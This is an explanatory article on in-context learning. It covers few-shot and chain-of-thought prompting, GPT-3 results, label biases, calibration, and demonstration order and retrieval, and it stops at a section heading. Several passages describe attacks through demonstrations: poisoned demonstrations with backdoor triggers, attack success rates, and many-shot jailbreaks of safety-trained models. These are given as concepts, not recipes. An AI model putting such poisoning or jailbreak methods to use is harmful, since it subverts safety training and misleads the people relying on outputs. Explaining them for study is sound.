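# Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting: how language models follow demonstrations, and how that can be exploited

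## What it means to prompt with demonstrations

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Someone who wants it to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones can describe the task in words, or paste in a few correctly labelled reviews followed by one without a label. The model will often give the right label for the last review, although nobody trained it for that task. Each labelled review is a *demonstration*, an input shown with its answer in the prompt, and the unlabelled review is the *query*. *In-context learning* (ICL) is doing a task by conditioning on demonstrations, with the network's weights unchanged.

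### Predicting the next token

Text enters the model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole sequence as the product of these single predictions:

$$\Pr(t_1, \ldots, t_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \Pr(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

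Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make a huge body of text as probable as possible under this product. To generate text, software picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. The text the model starts from is the *prompt*. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens the network can process at once.

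Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, that training documents sometimes contain the same small task several times in a row, such as sums on a page of solved arithmetic. To predict the tenth line of such a page well, a model has to work out the task from the first nine. Pretraining rewards good predictions, so training a model to continue text can also train it to pick up a task from examples. Brown and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a model given demonstrations by a user recognises a task from its training (*task recognition*) or learns a new rule from the demonstrations themselves (*task learning*).

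### Demonstrations in place of fine-tuning

The older way to make a pretrained model do a particular task is *fine-tuning*, which changes the model's weights by training it further on labelled examples of that task. According to Brown and colleagues, this typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and every new task needs its own dataset. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds to every later prompt, whereas a demonstration has an effect only while it is in the context window.

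Prompts are named for the number of demonstrations they contain. A *zero-shot* prompt has none, only an instruction or the bare query. A *few-shot* prompt has a handful to some tens. (*A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that "few-shot learning" in older machine learning meant updating the weights on a few examples. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged.) *Many-shot* prompts have hundreds of demonstrations or more, and became possible only with longer context windows. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, which typically held 10 to 100 demonstrations, so each demonstration took up very roughly 20 to 200 tokens. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) gives windows of up to 128,000 tokens for two later models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5. With demonstrations of the same length, a window that size would hold roughly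 640 to 6,400.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that on many datasets with a large number of possible labels, performance kept rising into the thousands of demonstrations. In their comparison, fine-tuning needed more data than in-context learning but could overtake it with enough data. The two methods therefore overlap in what they can achieve, but they differ greatly in who can use them, because fine-tuning requires access to a training process while prompting requires only the ability to give the model text.

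### The prediction as a formula

Write the demonstrations as $k$ pairs $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_k, y_k)$, the query as $x$, and the set of allowed answers as $\mathcal{C}$. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, state the model's prediction as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{C}} \; p(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

The prediction is the allowed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability after all the pairs and the query. The zero-shot version drops the pairs and leaves $p(y \mid x)$. Both versions use the same model weights, so any difference between their predictions comes from the added text. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) still uses essentially the same formula.

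A short prompt from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, shows the formula at work:

```
Input: Subpar acting.     Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film.    Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing.           Sentiment:
```

Here $k = 2$. The first pair is $x_1$ = "Subpar acting." with $y_1$ = "Negative", the second is $x_2$ = "Beautiful film." with $y_2$ = "Positive", the query $x$ is "Amazing.", and $\mathcal{C}$ contains the two label words. The model produces a probability for every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Suppose, with invented figures, that "Positive" gets 0.60, "Negative" gets 0.15, and all other tokens together get 0.25. The formula compares only the two labels, so the prediction is "Positive", with 0.60 / 0.75 = 80% of their combined probability. The rule "judge whether the reviewer liked the film" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model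 has to infer it from the pairs, the label words and the layout.

The demonstrations also affect the answer in ways that have little to do with the query. Zhao and colleagues replaced the query "Amazing." with "N/A", which expresses no sentiment, and GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, where an unbiased classifier would give 50%. In another test, they gave a smaller version of GPT-3 four correctly labelled film reviews. Changing only the order of the reviews could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. Whoever arranges the demonstrations can therefore have some influence on the answer without using any false labels.

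By the product rule, the probability of an answer longer than one token is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This puts long answers at a disadvantage because every extra factor is at most 1, so Brown and colleagues mostly compared probabilities per token. Open-ended tasks have no fixed set $\mathcal{C}$, so the software generates the answer token by token. It may take the most likely token each time or draw at random from the distribution; *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the whole setup as a random draw. The choice matters when an answer is harmful. An argmax never selects an answer with a probability of 1% when a more likely one exists, but random draws produce it about once in a hundred tries.

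Some experiments track an answer's probability directly, using its *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability. A lower NLL means a more likely answer. With natural logarithms, an answer with probability 0.5 has an NLL of 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 has an NLL of 4.61. NLL is useful because it shows changes in the probability of answers that are still too unlikely to appear in a sample.

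### Demonstrations that show the reasoning

The demonstrations so far give an answer and nothing else. A *chain of thought* (CoT) is a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that comes before the answer, and a *CoT demonstration* includes those steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced the method and reported large gains on arithmetic for the biggest models of the time. Here is one question in both forms, shortened from an example in Xiao and Zhu's textbook:

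| | Plain demonstration | CoT demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Tom has 12 marbles. He wins 7, loses 5 and gets 3 as a present. How many has he now? | The same question |
| Answer | The answer is 17. | Winning 7 gives 12 + 7 = 19. Losing 5 leaves 14. The present makes 14 + 3 = 17. The answer is 17. |

Xiao and Zhu follow it with a query of the same kind: Jack has 7 apples, eats 2, gets 5 more and gives away 3. In their illustration the model answers 10 without a demonstration, 12 after the plain one, and 7, which is right, after the CoT one. This is a textbook example and no measurement, but it does show what the format changes. After the plain demonstration the model has to produce the total straight away. After the CoT demonstration it writes out steps first, because that is what an answer in this prompt looks like, and each step it writes becomes text that the next prediction can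 use. Call everything in the prompt $D$, the reasoning $r$ and the final answer $a$. Then

$$p(r, a \mid D) = p(r \mid D) \; p(a \mid D, r)$$

and the second factor is the useful one, because it is easier to get 7 from "10 − 3" than from the whole story at once. It also means that an error in $r$ can carry through to $a$.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got models to write such steps without any demonstrations, a method called *zero-shot CoT*. They added a sentence such as "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then prompted it again with that reasoning included to get the final answer. By contrast, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) studies what happens when CoT demonstrations fill a long context window.

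### What later training adds

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. *Instruction tuning* trains it to answer instead. Developers fine-tune the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, across many tasks at once, and compute the training loss only on the response. According to Xiao and Zhu, the dataset usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, or sometimes fewer if the quality is high. The tuned model can follow instructions for tasks that were not in the dataset.

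A further stage uses human judgement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its InstructGPT models. People compared alternative outputs, and reinforcement learning then trained GPT-3 to favour the kind they preferred. Developers usually train a second model on the comparisons to score outputs automatically. *Safety training* is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and it can use either technique. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a request for instructions on building a weapon. Without careful training, a model may simply list the steps, because its training text contains many similar questions followed by answers.

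Safety training makes a refusal a likely continuation when the prompt contains a harmful request. But the probability of any continuation is still conditional on the entire prompt, and the model can still follow a pattern of demonstrations. Dong and colleagues describe instruction tuning that improved both few-shot and zero-shot performance. Chat products insert markers to separate a developer's instructions from a user's message, but those markers are also tokens, and their influence depends on training.

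### Terms for measuring attacks

The *attack surface* of a system is the set of places where an adversary can influence what it does. With ICL, the demonstrations are one of those places. A *poisoned demonstration* is one that an adversary has written or altered in order to change the model's answers. Some attacks aim to change the answer only on certain inputs, and these use a *backdoor trigger*, a feature of the input that switches the model to an answer of the attacker's choosing. (Kojima and colleagues call their step-by-step sentence a "trigger" as well. It has nothing to do with backdoors.)

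Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on ordinary inputs while the attack is in place. In an invented test with 200 reviews, half of them unfavourable, the attacker wants the model to answer "Positive" whenever the trigger is present. The tester adds the trigger to the 100 unfavourable reviews and the model labels 85 of them "Positive", so the ASR is 85%. Without the trigger, the model labels 184 of the 200 reviews correctly, so clean accuracy is 92%. Either number alone can mislead. For example, poisoned demonstrations that made the model answer "Positive" to everything would reach an ASR of 100%, but clean accuracy would fall to 50%, making the attack easy to notice.

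A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what it was trained to refuse. The attack success rate (ASR) for jailbreaks is the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. A person or another model judges what counts as complying, so rates from studies with different judges are not directly comparable.

### Who writes the demonstrations

An adversary may be able to lower a model's accuracy by choosing ambiguous demonstrations, without using false labels or hidden triggers. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only how informative the demonstrations were. In one task the model had to match countries with sports, and in another, companies with people such as their founders. For each task the researchers built one pool of ten pairs that left the relation ambiguous and another of ten pairs that identified it. They drew two,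 four or eight demonstrations from one pool, keeping the template and the distribution of queries the same. The identifying pairs gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and the gap generally widened as the number of demonstrations grew.

In the experiments above, the people who chose the demonstrations wanted the model to succeed. In a deployed system, the demonstrations may come from a developer, a user, or a program that searches a database for examples similar to the query, and the person who reads the answer may never see them. The model has no separate record of its intended task and infers it from the prompt, so whoever writes the demonstrations may be able to change what the model does.

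## GPT-3 and few-shot prompting across language tasks

In-context learning worked poorly before GPT-3. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, scored 55 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned system. It got 4% right on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into a search engine. Brown and colleagues suspected that the models were too small and designed an experiment to test this.

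### Eight sizes and three conditions

OpenAI trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion weights, each on 300 billion tokens of text. "GPT-3" usually refers to the largest. OpenAI ran the same tests on every model in three conditions: zero-shot (no demonstrations), one-shot (one demonstration) and few-shot (as many demonstrations as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100).

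For each query, the researchers usually drew the demonstrations at random from the task's training set. More demonstrations usually helped, but not always, so when a task had a separate development set, they tested several numbers of demonstrations on it and used the best one. The few-shot scores therefore depend slightly on labelled data that never appeared in the prompt.

Across 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy, zero-shot performance rose steadily with model size, and few-shot performance rose faster. Brown and colleagues took the widening gap as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning, though they warned against treating the aggregate as a rigorous benchmark. The results for individual tasks, shown in the table, are more informative. CoQA and QuAC scores are F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. Translation scores are BLEU,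 which measures overlap with a reference translation. The rest are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best other system listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
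| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| HellaSwag (best ending to a story) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| QuAC (dialogue about a passage) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE-h (high-school reading exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

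One translated sentence pair raised GPT-3's Romanian-to-English score from 19.9 to 38.6. A single pair is too little to learn Romanian from, so the model must already have been able to translate it, and the demonstration mostly indicated what kind of output to produce. From English to Romanian, GPT-3 scored only 21.0 even with dozens of pairs. This may be partly because 93% of the words in the training data were English. Brown and colleagues also suspect the tokenizer, which they reused from GPT-2 and which was built for English text.

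LAMBADA, a *cloze* (fill-in-the-blank) task, shows what a demonstration can convey that the bare text can't. The answer is always the last word of a sentence, but a model that merely continues the passage has no way of knowing this and gives some of its probability to words that would keep the sentence going. The demonstrations showed short passages with a blank at the end, each followed by the one missing word. With these, GPT-3 reached 86.4%, over 18 points above the previous record. The smallest model got almost 20 points *worse* with the same prompts. A single demonstration always did worse than none, perhaps, Brown and colleagues suggest, because the models need several before they recognise the pattern. (The zero-shot prompts used a different layout, so the comparison mixes the effect of the layout with that of the demonstrations.)

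### Against fine-tuned systems

SuperGLUE is a collection of eight language-understanding tasks that researchers used at the time to compare fine-tuned models. With 32 demonstrations per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. BERT-Large, a much smaller model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. GPT-3's scores varied widely between tasks. On COPA, where the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event, it scored 92.0, compared with the record of 94.8. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4, slightly below the 50 expected from guessing.

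Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of WiC, and none worked well. They noticed that GPT-3 tended to be weak at tasks that required comparing two pieces of text. ANLI is another such task. It asks whether one sentence follows from another, and people wrote its questions to defeat language models. Even with demonstrations, all the smaller models stayed at chance, around 33%. Only the 175-billion-parameter model did noticeably better, closing almost half the gap between chance and the best system in the hardest of three rounds. GPT-3 failed differently on RACE and QuAC, where its zero-shot scores were poor and the full set of demonstrations added only 1.3 and 2.8 points. Demonstrations seem to help most when the model is already able to do a task but needs to be shown what the task is.

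The table supports only limited conclusions about fine-tuning, because Brown and colleagues never fine-tuned GPT-3 and instead compared its few-shot scores with those of other, mostly much smaller, fine-tuned models. They also found that some test questions had got into the training data because a bug had disabled part of the filter meant to remove them. They estimated that the effect was close to zero on most datasets, and they marked or withheld the doubtful scores. The experiment did show that a single set of weights could do dozens of tasks tolerably well, and a few of them at record level, when only the prompt changed.

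### Biases towards particular answers

The results behind those averages depended heavily on the particular prompt. Zhao and colleagues traced much of this instability to three biases in how the model chose answers.

The first is *majority-label bias*, a preference for answers that are frequent in the prompt. It can make one demonstration worse than none. On DBPedia, a task with 14 topic labels, the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one. The researchers attributed such drops to the model repeating the only label it had seen. The bias also appears outside classification. When they gave the model four factual questions with answers and then a fifth question, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four, although the correct answer was among those four only 24.7% of the time.

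*Recency bias* is the model's tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt, and it can occur even when most of the examples have a different answer. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although only half were negative. In the factual task, the model repeated the first answer 8.5 percentage points more often than was correct, and the fourth 16.1 points more often.

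*Common-token bias* is the model's tendency to predict words that are common in ordinary text. It comes from pretraining, not the demonstrations. On DBPedia, whose classes are equally frequent, the model predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Across all 14 labels, how often the model predicted a label correlated with how often the label's name appears on the web (r = 0.67).

### Calibration

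Zhao and colleagues found that the three biases together usually just shift the model's probabilities towards one answer. In one of their film-review prompts, the model could tell positive reviews from negative ones, but it leaned so far towards "Positive" that the usual cut-off of 50% produced many errors. A cut-off of 68% would have classified 94% of reviews correctly.

Finding the right threshold normally takes labelled data. Their *contextual calibration* does without, by using the "N/A" test from the earlier example: whatever preference the model shows for such a *content-free input* counts as bias. Let $p_{\text{cf}}(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ for the content-free input and $p(y)$ its probability for the real query. The corrected probability is

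$$q(y) = \frac{p(y) / p_{\text{cf}}(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y') / p_{\text{cf}}(y')}$$

Suppose the model assigns a content-free input probabilities of 0.7 for "Positive" and 0.3 for "Negative", and assigns a real review 0.6 and 0.4. Without correction, the model labels the review "Positive".

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Content-free input | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Review | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Review divided by content-free input | 0.857 | 1.333 |
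| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The label changes to "Negative" because the review made "Positive" less likely than it was with no review. With two labels, the correction moves the cut-off from 0.5 to the content-free probability, so here a review counts as positive only if the model gives "Positive" a probability above 0.7. The final rescaling turns the scores into probabilities and never changes which label scores highest.

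Zhao and colleagues averaged over three content-free inputs ("N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string). The gains reached 30 percentage points. On AGNews, which sorts news stories into four topics, the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy with four demonstrations rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across different sets of demonstrations fell from 10.9 to 1.3. Gains were small or absent where the uncorrected model already did well, and a few scores fell slightly.

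Calibration assumes that an input with no content should give all answers equal probabilities. That suits a balanced test set, but in a task where one answer is much more common, such as spotting rare fraudulent messages, it would discard useful information. The choice of content-free input also matters, and later methods tried to improve on it. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes one method that estimates the bias from random words taken from the task's texts.

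### The order of the demonstrations

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that calibration does not remove most of the effect of order, so the biases do not fully explain it. They tried every order of two demonstrations on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 with calibration. Accuracy was much higher than without calibration, but it still varied a great deal from prompt to prompt.

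Their main experiment took four film reviews, two positive and two negative, and ran all 24 possible orders through models with 0.1 to 175 billion weights. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. A good order for one model was not necessarily good for another. One order scored 88.7% on the 1.5-billion version of GPT-2 but 51.6% on the 0.8-billion version. The rankings of the 24 orders had almost no correlation (0.05) between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3. Larger models were steadier on some tasks. The 175-billion model averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6, but 71.2% on telling subjective from objective sentences, with a standard deviation of 7.3.

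A developer with plenty of labelled data could test every order and keep the best, but then few-shot prompting would lose much of its point. Lu and colleagues instead had the model generate its own test set. They prompted it with each of the 24 orders and let it write further made-up reviews, pooled these, and discarded the labels it had attached. Then they classified the pool under each order and computed the entropy of the predicted labels,

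$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the pool that gets label $v$. An order that splits the pool evenly between two labels has an entropy of 0.69, and one that calls 95% of it positive has 0.20. Most of the bad orders failed in just this lopsided way, so the researchers favoured orders with high entropy. On the 1.5-billion GPT-2 this raised film-review accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%. Across eleven tasks, the selection methods brought a relative improvement of 13% on average. Like calibration, the entropy rule rests on the expectation that the answers are roughly balanced.

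Later models have the same problem. *Order Matters* (2025) compares reordering a fixed set of demonstrations with choosing different ones, and reports that good demonstrations often give weak results in a bad order and that universally good orders are hard to find. Long prompts may reduce the problem. Lu and colleagues saw no reliable improvement from adding demonstrations within GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens, but Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling mattered less with much longer contexts. Grouping demonstrations by label still hurt performance, as one would expect from recency bias.

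### Demonstrations that resemble the query

Brown and colleagues drew their demonstrations at random. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, chose them to suit each query. A separate, smaller network, the *encoder*, turns each training input into a vector, a list of numbers, so that inputs with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. Their method encodes the query in the same way, finds the training inputs with the nearest vectors, and puts those inputs into the prompt with their answers.

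In a first check on 100 factual questions from Natural Questions, GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the ten nearest demonstrations and 31% with the ten farthest. In the full tests, using the nearest demonstrations raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 28.6% to 41.6%, above the 36.6% of a fine-tuned model that also had no documents to consult. The BLEU score for describing tables in words rose from 28.4 to 40.3, and accuracy on film reviews rose from 88.0% to 92.0%. However, the method depends on how the encoder measures similarity. On TriviaQA, choosing demonstrations with a general-purpose encoder worked slightly worse than choosing them at random (57.5% against 59.2%), while an encoder trained further on pairs of related sentences did better (62.4%).

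To test whether GPT-3 was just copying answers from the nearest demonstrations, Liu and colleagues removed the model and took the answer directly from those demonstrations. This scored 50.2% on film reviews, no better than chance, and 24.0% on Natural Questions, so the model was contributing something. But some of the Natural Questions demonstrations did give away the answer. For a question about which garden a palace garden in Delhi was modelled on, the retrieved set included almost the same question, with "The Persian style of architecture" as its answer.

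In other cases, the retrieved demonstrations seem instead to clarify the task. When asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 with random demonstrations answered with a library. The retrieved demonstrations were questions about where the formula for the area of a circle and the name of a dog breed came from, and their answers were people. With these demonstrations, GPT-3 answered Melvil Dewey. Both effects contribute to the overall gain, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

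Liu and colleagues found that the order of the retrieved demonstrations hardly mattered on Natural Questions, where five arrangements scored between 41.6% and 42.8%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lu and colleagues. Their tasks had a few labels that recurred throughout the prompt, so the model could over-predict one of them, whereas factual questions mostly have different answers. Liu and colleagues also used 64 demonstrations, while Lu and colleagues mostly used four.

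### Hundreds of demonstrations

Longer context windows let researchers choose demonstrations less carefully. According to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found that many-shot prompting improved substantially on few-shot prompting across various tasks. Researchers then tended to draw one random set of demonstrations and reuse it for every query. Bertsch and colleagues provide some support for this practice. They found that retrieving similar demonstrations worked very well in short prompts, but its advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew.

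The gains extend to images. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite photographs classified by land use, many demonstrations raised Gemini's accuracy 38% above zero-shot and 31% above its accuracy with ten demonstrations. The average improvement over zero-shot was 17% for both models. That figure uses the best-performing number of demonstrations for each dataset, so it slightly overstates the benefit. On one dataset about drug molecules, Gemini's performance peaked at 40 demonstrations and varied erratically around that number.

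More demonstrations do not always help, then, and the kind of task seems to matter. In *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024), Gemini's accuracy rose with every increase in the number of demonstrations on dialogue classification and on two tasks that draw mostly on knowledge. Additional demonstrations did not help on two tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as tracking objects as people swap them. All of these experiments had cooperative aims, but a long prompt can hold just as many demonstrations of something harmful, and the effect of each additional harmful demonstration follows a regular curve.

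### What instruction tuning left for demonstrations to do

GPT-3 needed demonstrations partly because it followed instructions badly, a problem that instruction tuning largely fixed. According to *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026), instruction-tuned models given no demonstrations sometimes match or beat few-shot prompting or larger untuned models.

The benefit of demonstrations is less predictable than it was for GPT-3. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 instruction-tuned models on simple, self-contained instructions, with no demonstrations and then with three. The share of acceptable answers rose in 12 of the 20, mostly by a small amount. Size didn't predict which models improved, although Brown and colleagues had found that larger models benefited more. In the Qwen family, the models with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion weights improved, and those with 0.5, 7 and 14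 billion didn't. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. Results on reasoning benchmarks are also inconsistent. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), CoT demonstrations lowered the scores of three out of five untuned models on school mathematics but raised the same three models' scores on medical calculations.

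The laboratories' advice to developers has moved in the same direction. OpenAI's help page on prompt engineering recommends starting zero-shot, adding demonstrations if that fails, and fine-tuning only if both fail. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* distinguishes models such as o3 and o4-mini, which the company trained to think at length before answering, from ordinary GPT models, and tells developers to prompt them differently. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its advice to try reasoning models without examples first, because they often don't need them, and to add some if the output requirements are more complex.

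That last condition matches what Anthropic recommends for its Claude models. In *Prompting best practices*, which covers models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, the company calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer "output format, tone, and structure". In an edition from earlier in 2026, it suggested using three to five. Anthropic also tells developers to vary their examples enough that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. Zhao and colleagues had measured some patterns of this kind five years earlier, in the balance and position of labels.

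Anthropic has partly reversed its advice on examples for agents, which act by calling software tools. Its older documentation said that more examples meant better performance. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works on the company's coding agent, writes that examples of tool use confine the newest models to a narrow range of approaches. He suggests designing the tool so that its options make its use clear. For example, a model can infer much about how to use a to-do list if items can only be "pending", "in progress" or "completed". Anthropic removed over 80% of the coding agent's standing instructions with no measurable loss on the company's coding tests. The cut covered rules and repetition as well as examples, so it doesn't show the effect of removing examples alone. Still, the two pieces of advice are compatible.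 Demonstrations pull a model's output towards what they show, which helps when a developer wants one fixed format but can keep the model from finding a better approach by itself.

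## Chain-of-thought demonstrations and when they help

Plain few-shot prompting did badly on problems that take several steps. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems, most of which need three or four simple steps. Given eight plain demonstrations, Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, solved 17.9% of the problems. Wei and colleagues raised this to 56.9% by adding the steps leading to each answer in the eight demonstrations.

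### Eight worked solutions

The researchers wrote the eight demonstrations by hand, didn't tune the wording, and used the same eight for four of their five sets of mathematics problems. The fifth set was multiple-choice, so they took four demonstrations from its training set. They tested models from five families, ranging from 350 million to 540 billion weights.

Chain-of-thought demonstrations improved accuracy only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored lower than with demonstrations that had no reasoning, as expected if errors in the reasoning carry through to the answer. Accuracy also improved more on harder problems. It more than doubled on GSM8K for the largest GPT and PaLM models, but on single-step problems it rose only slightly or fell.

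A right answer can come from bad reasoning, so Wei and colleagues read 100 of the chains that LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights, had written for GSM8K. The reasoning was correct in 48 of the 50 chains that ended in a right answer. Of the 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 23 were nearly right, with a slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The other 27 reflected a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent.

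The models could also apply the demonstrated steps to longer inputs. In one task they joined the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The demonstrations all used two-word names. On names of three or four words, plain prompting failed, while CoT prompting did better as models got larger, though not as well as on two-word names. Results on common-sense questions were mixed. With CoT prompting, PaLM judged whether sentences about sport were plausible with 95.4% accuracy, against 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast, but it gained almost nothing on CommonsenseQA, a general test of everyday knowledge.

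CoT demonstrations were also less fragile than the plain ones that Zhao, Lu and their colleagues had studied. Changing the order of the CoT demonstrations made little difference to arithmetic scores. When three of the researchers each wrote their own chains for the same questions, the scores varied, but every version beat plain demonstrations by a wide margin.

### Equations, dots and late reasoning

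A chain of thought gives a model an equation to evaluate, extra tokens to compute with, and perhaps a reminder of relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues altered the demonstrations to test each one separately on LaMDA and PaLM.

In one version, the demonstrations showed only an equation before the answer. This helped little on GSM8K, where the hard part is turning the story into an equation. It did help on one- and two-step problems, where the equation is easy to derive from the question.

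Another version replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. Each extra token gives the network another pass of computation before it answers, so the dots should have helped if computation alone were enough. The models scored about the same as with plain demonstrations. This rules out extra tokens as the explanation for these models, which had presumably never been trained to use dots this way.

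The last version put the reasoning after the answer, and accuracy again stayed near the plain baseline. The prompt still contained all the worked steps, so seeing them was not enough to improve accuracy. The model had to write its own steps before answering, because a token can only influence later tokens.

### Asking for the steps, and taking a vote

If the benefit comes from the steps the model writes, demonstrations may be only one way of getting it to write them. Zero-shot CoT, which Kojima and colleagues introduced, does this by adding one sentence to the prompt. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for a version of InstructGPT and for PaLM. The last two rows use *self-consistency*, a voting method.

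| Prompt | InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| Eight plain demonstrations | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| Eight CoT demonstrations | 48.7 | 56.9 |
| Zero-shot CoT with voting | not tested | 70.1 |
| Eight CoT demonstrations with voting | not tested | 74.4 |

On GSM8K math problems, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised InstructGPT's accuracy by 30.3 points over zero-shot prompting, about four fifths of the 38.3-point gain from eight CoT demonstrations. The same sentence was used for every task, whereas Kojima and colleagues found that demonstrations worked less well when their questions were of a different type from the query.

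Some zero-shot CoT results depend on the closing phrase used to extract the answer. On a task about tracking coin flips, InstructGPT's zero-shot score without reasoning was 12.8% with one phrase and 53.8% with another. The gain from reasoning was therefore 79 points with the first phrase and 34 with the second. On GSM8K, the choice of phrase hardly mattered.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the CoT demonstrations but changed how the model produced its answer. Instead of taking the most likely token each time, they drew 40 chains at random from the model for each problem and took the most common final answer. If $a_i$ is the answer at the end of chain $i$, and $m$ is the number of chains, the prediction is

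$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if chain $i$ ends in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The count estimates the total probability of an answer over every chain that could lead to it, $\sum_r p(r \mid D)\,p(a \mid D, r)$, whereas a single chain follows just one $r$.

In the earlier problem about Jack's apples, the right answer is 7. If 16 of 40 chains end in 7, nine end in 10, eight end in 12, and the other seven end in assorted numbers, the vote gives 7, although 60% of the chains are wrong. Voting works if correct chains tend to agree and mistaken ones tend to differ from one another, but it fails if the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

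Voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.1% to 78.0%. UL2, a model with 20 billion weights, only went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Voting also narrowed the lead of CoT demonstrations over zero-shot CoT on PaLM, from 13.9 points with a single chain to 4.3 points. The drawback is having to generate 40 chains for every question.

### Demonstrations with bad reasoning

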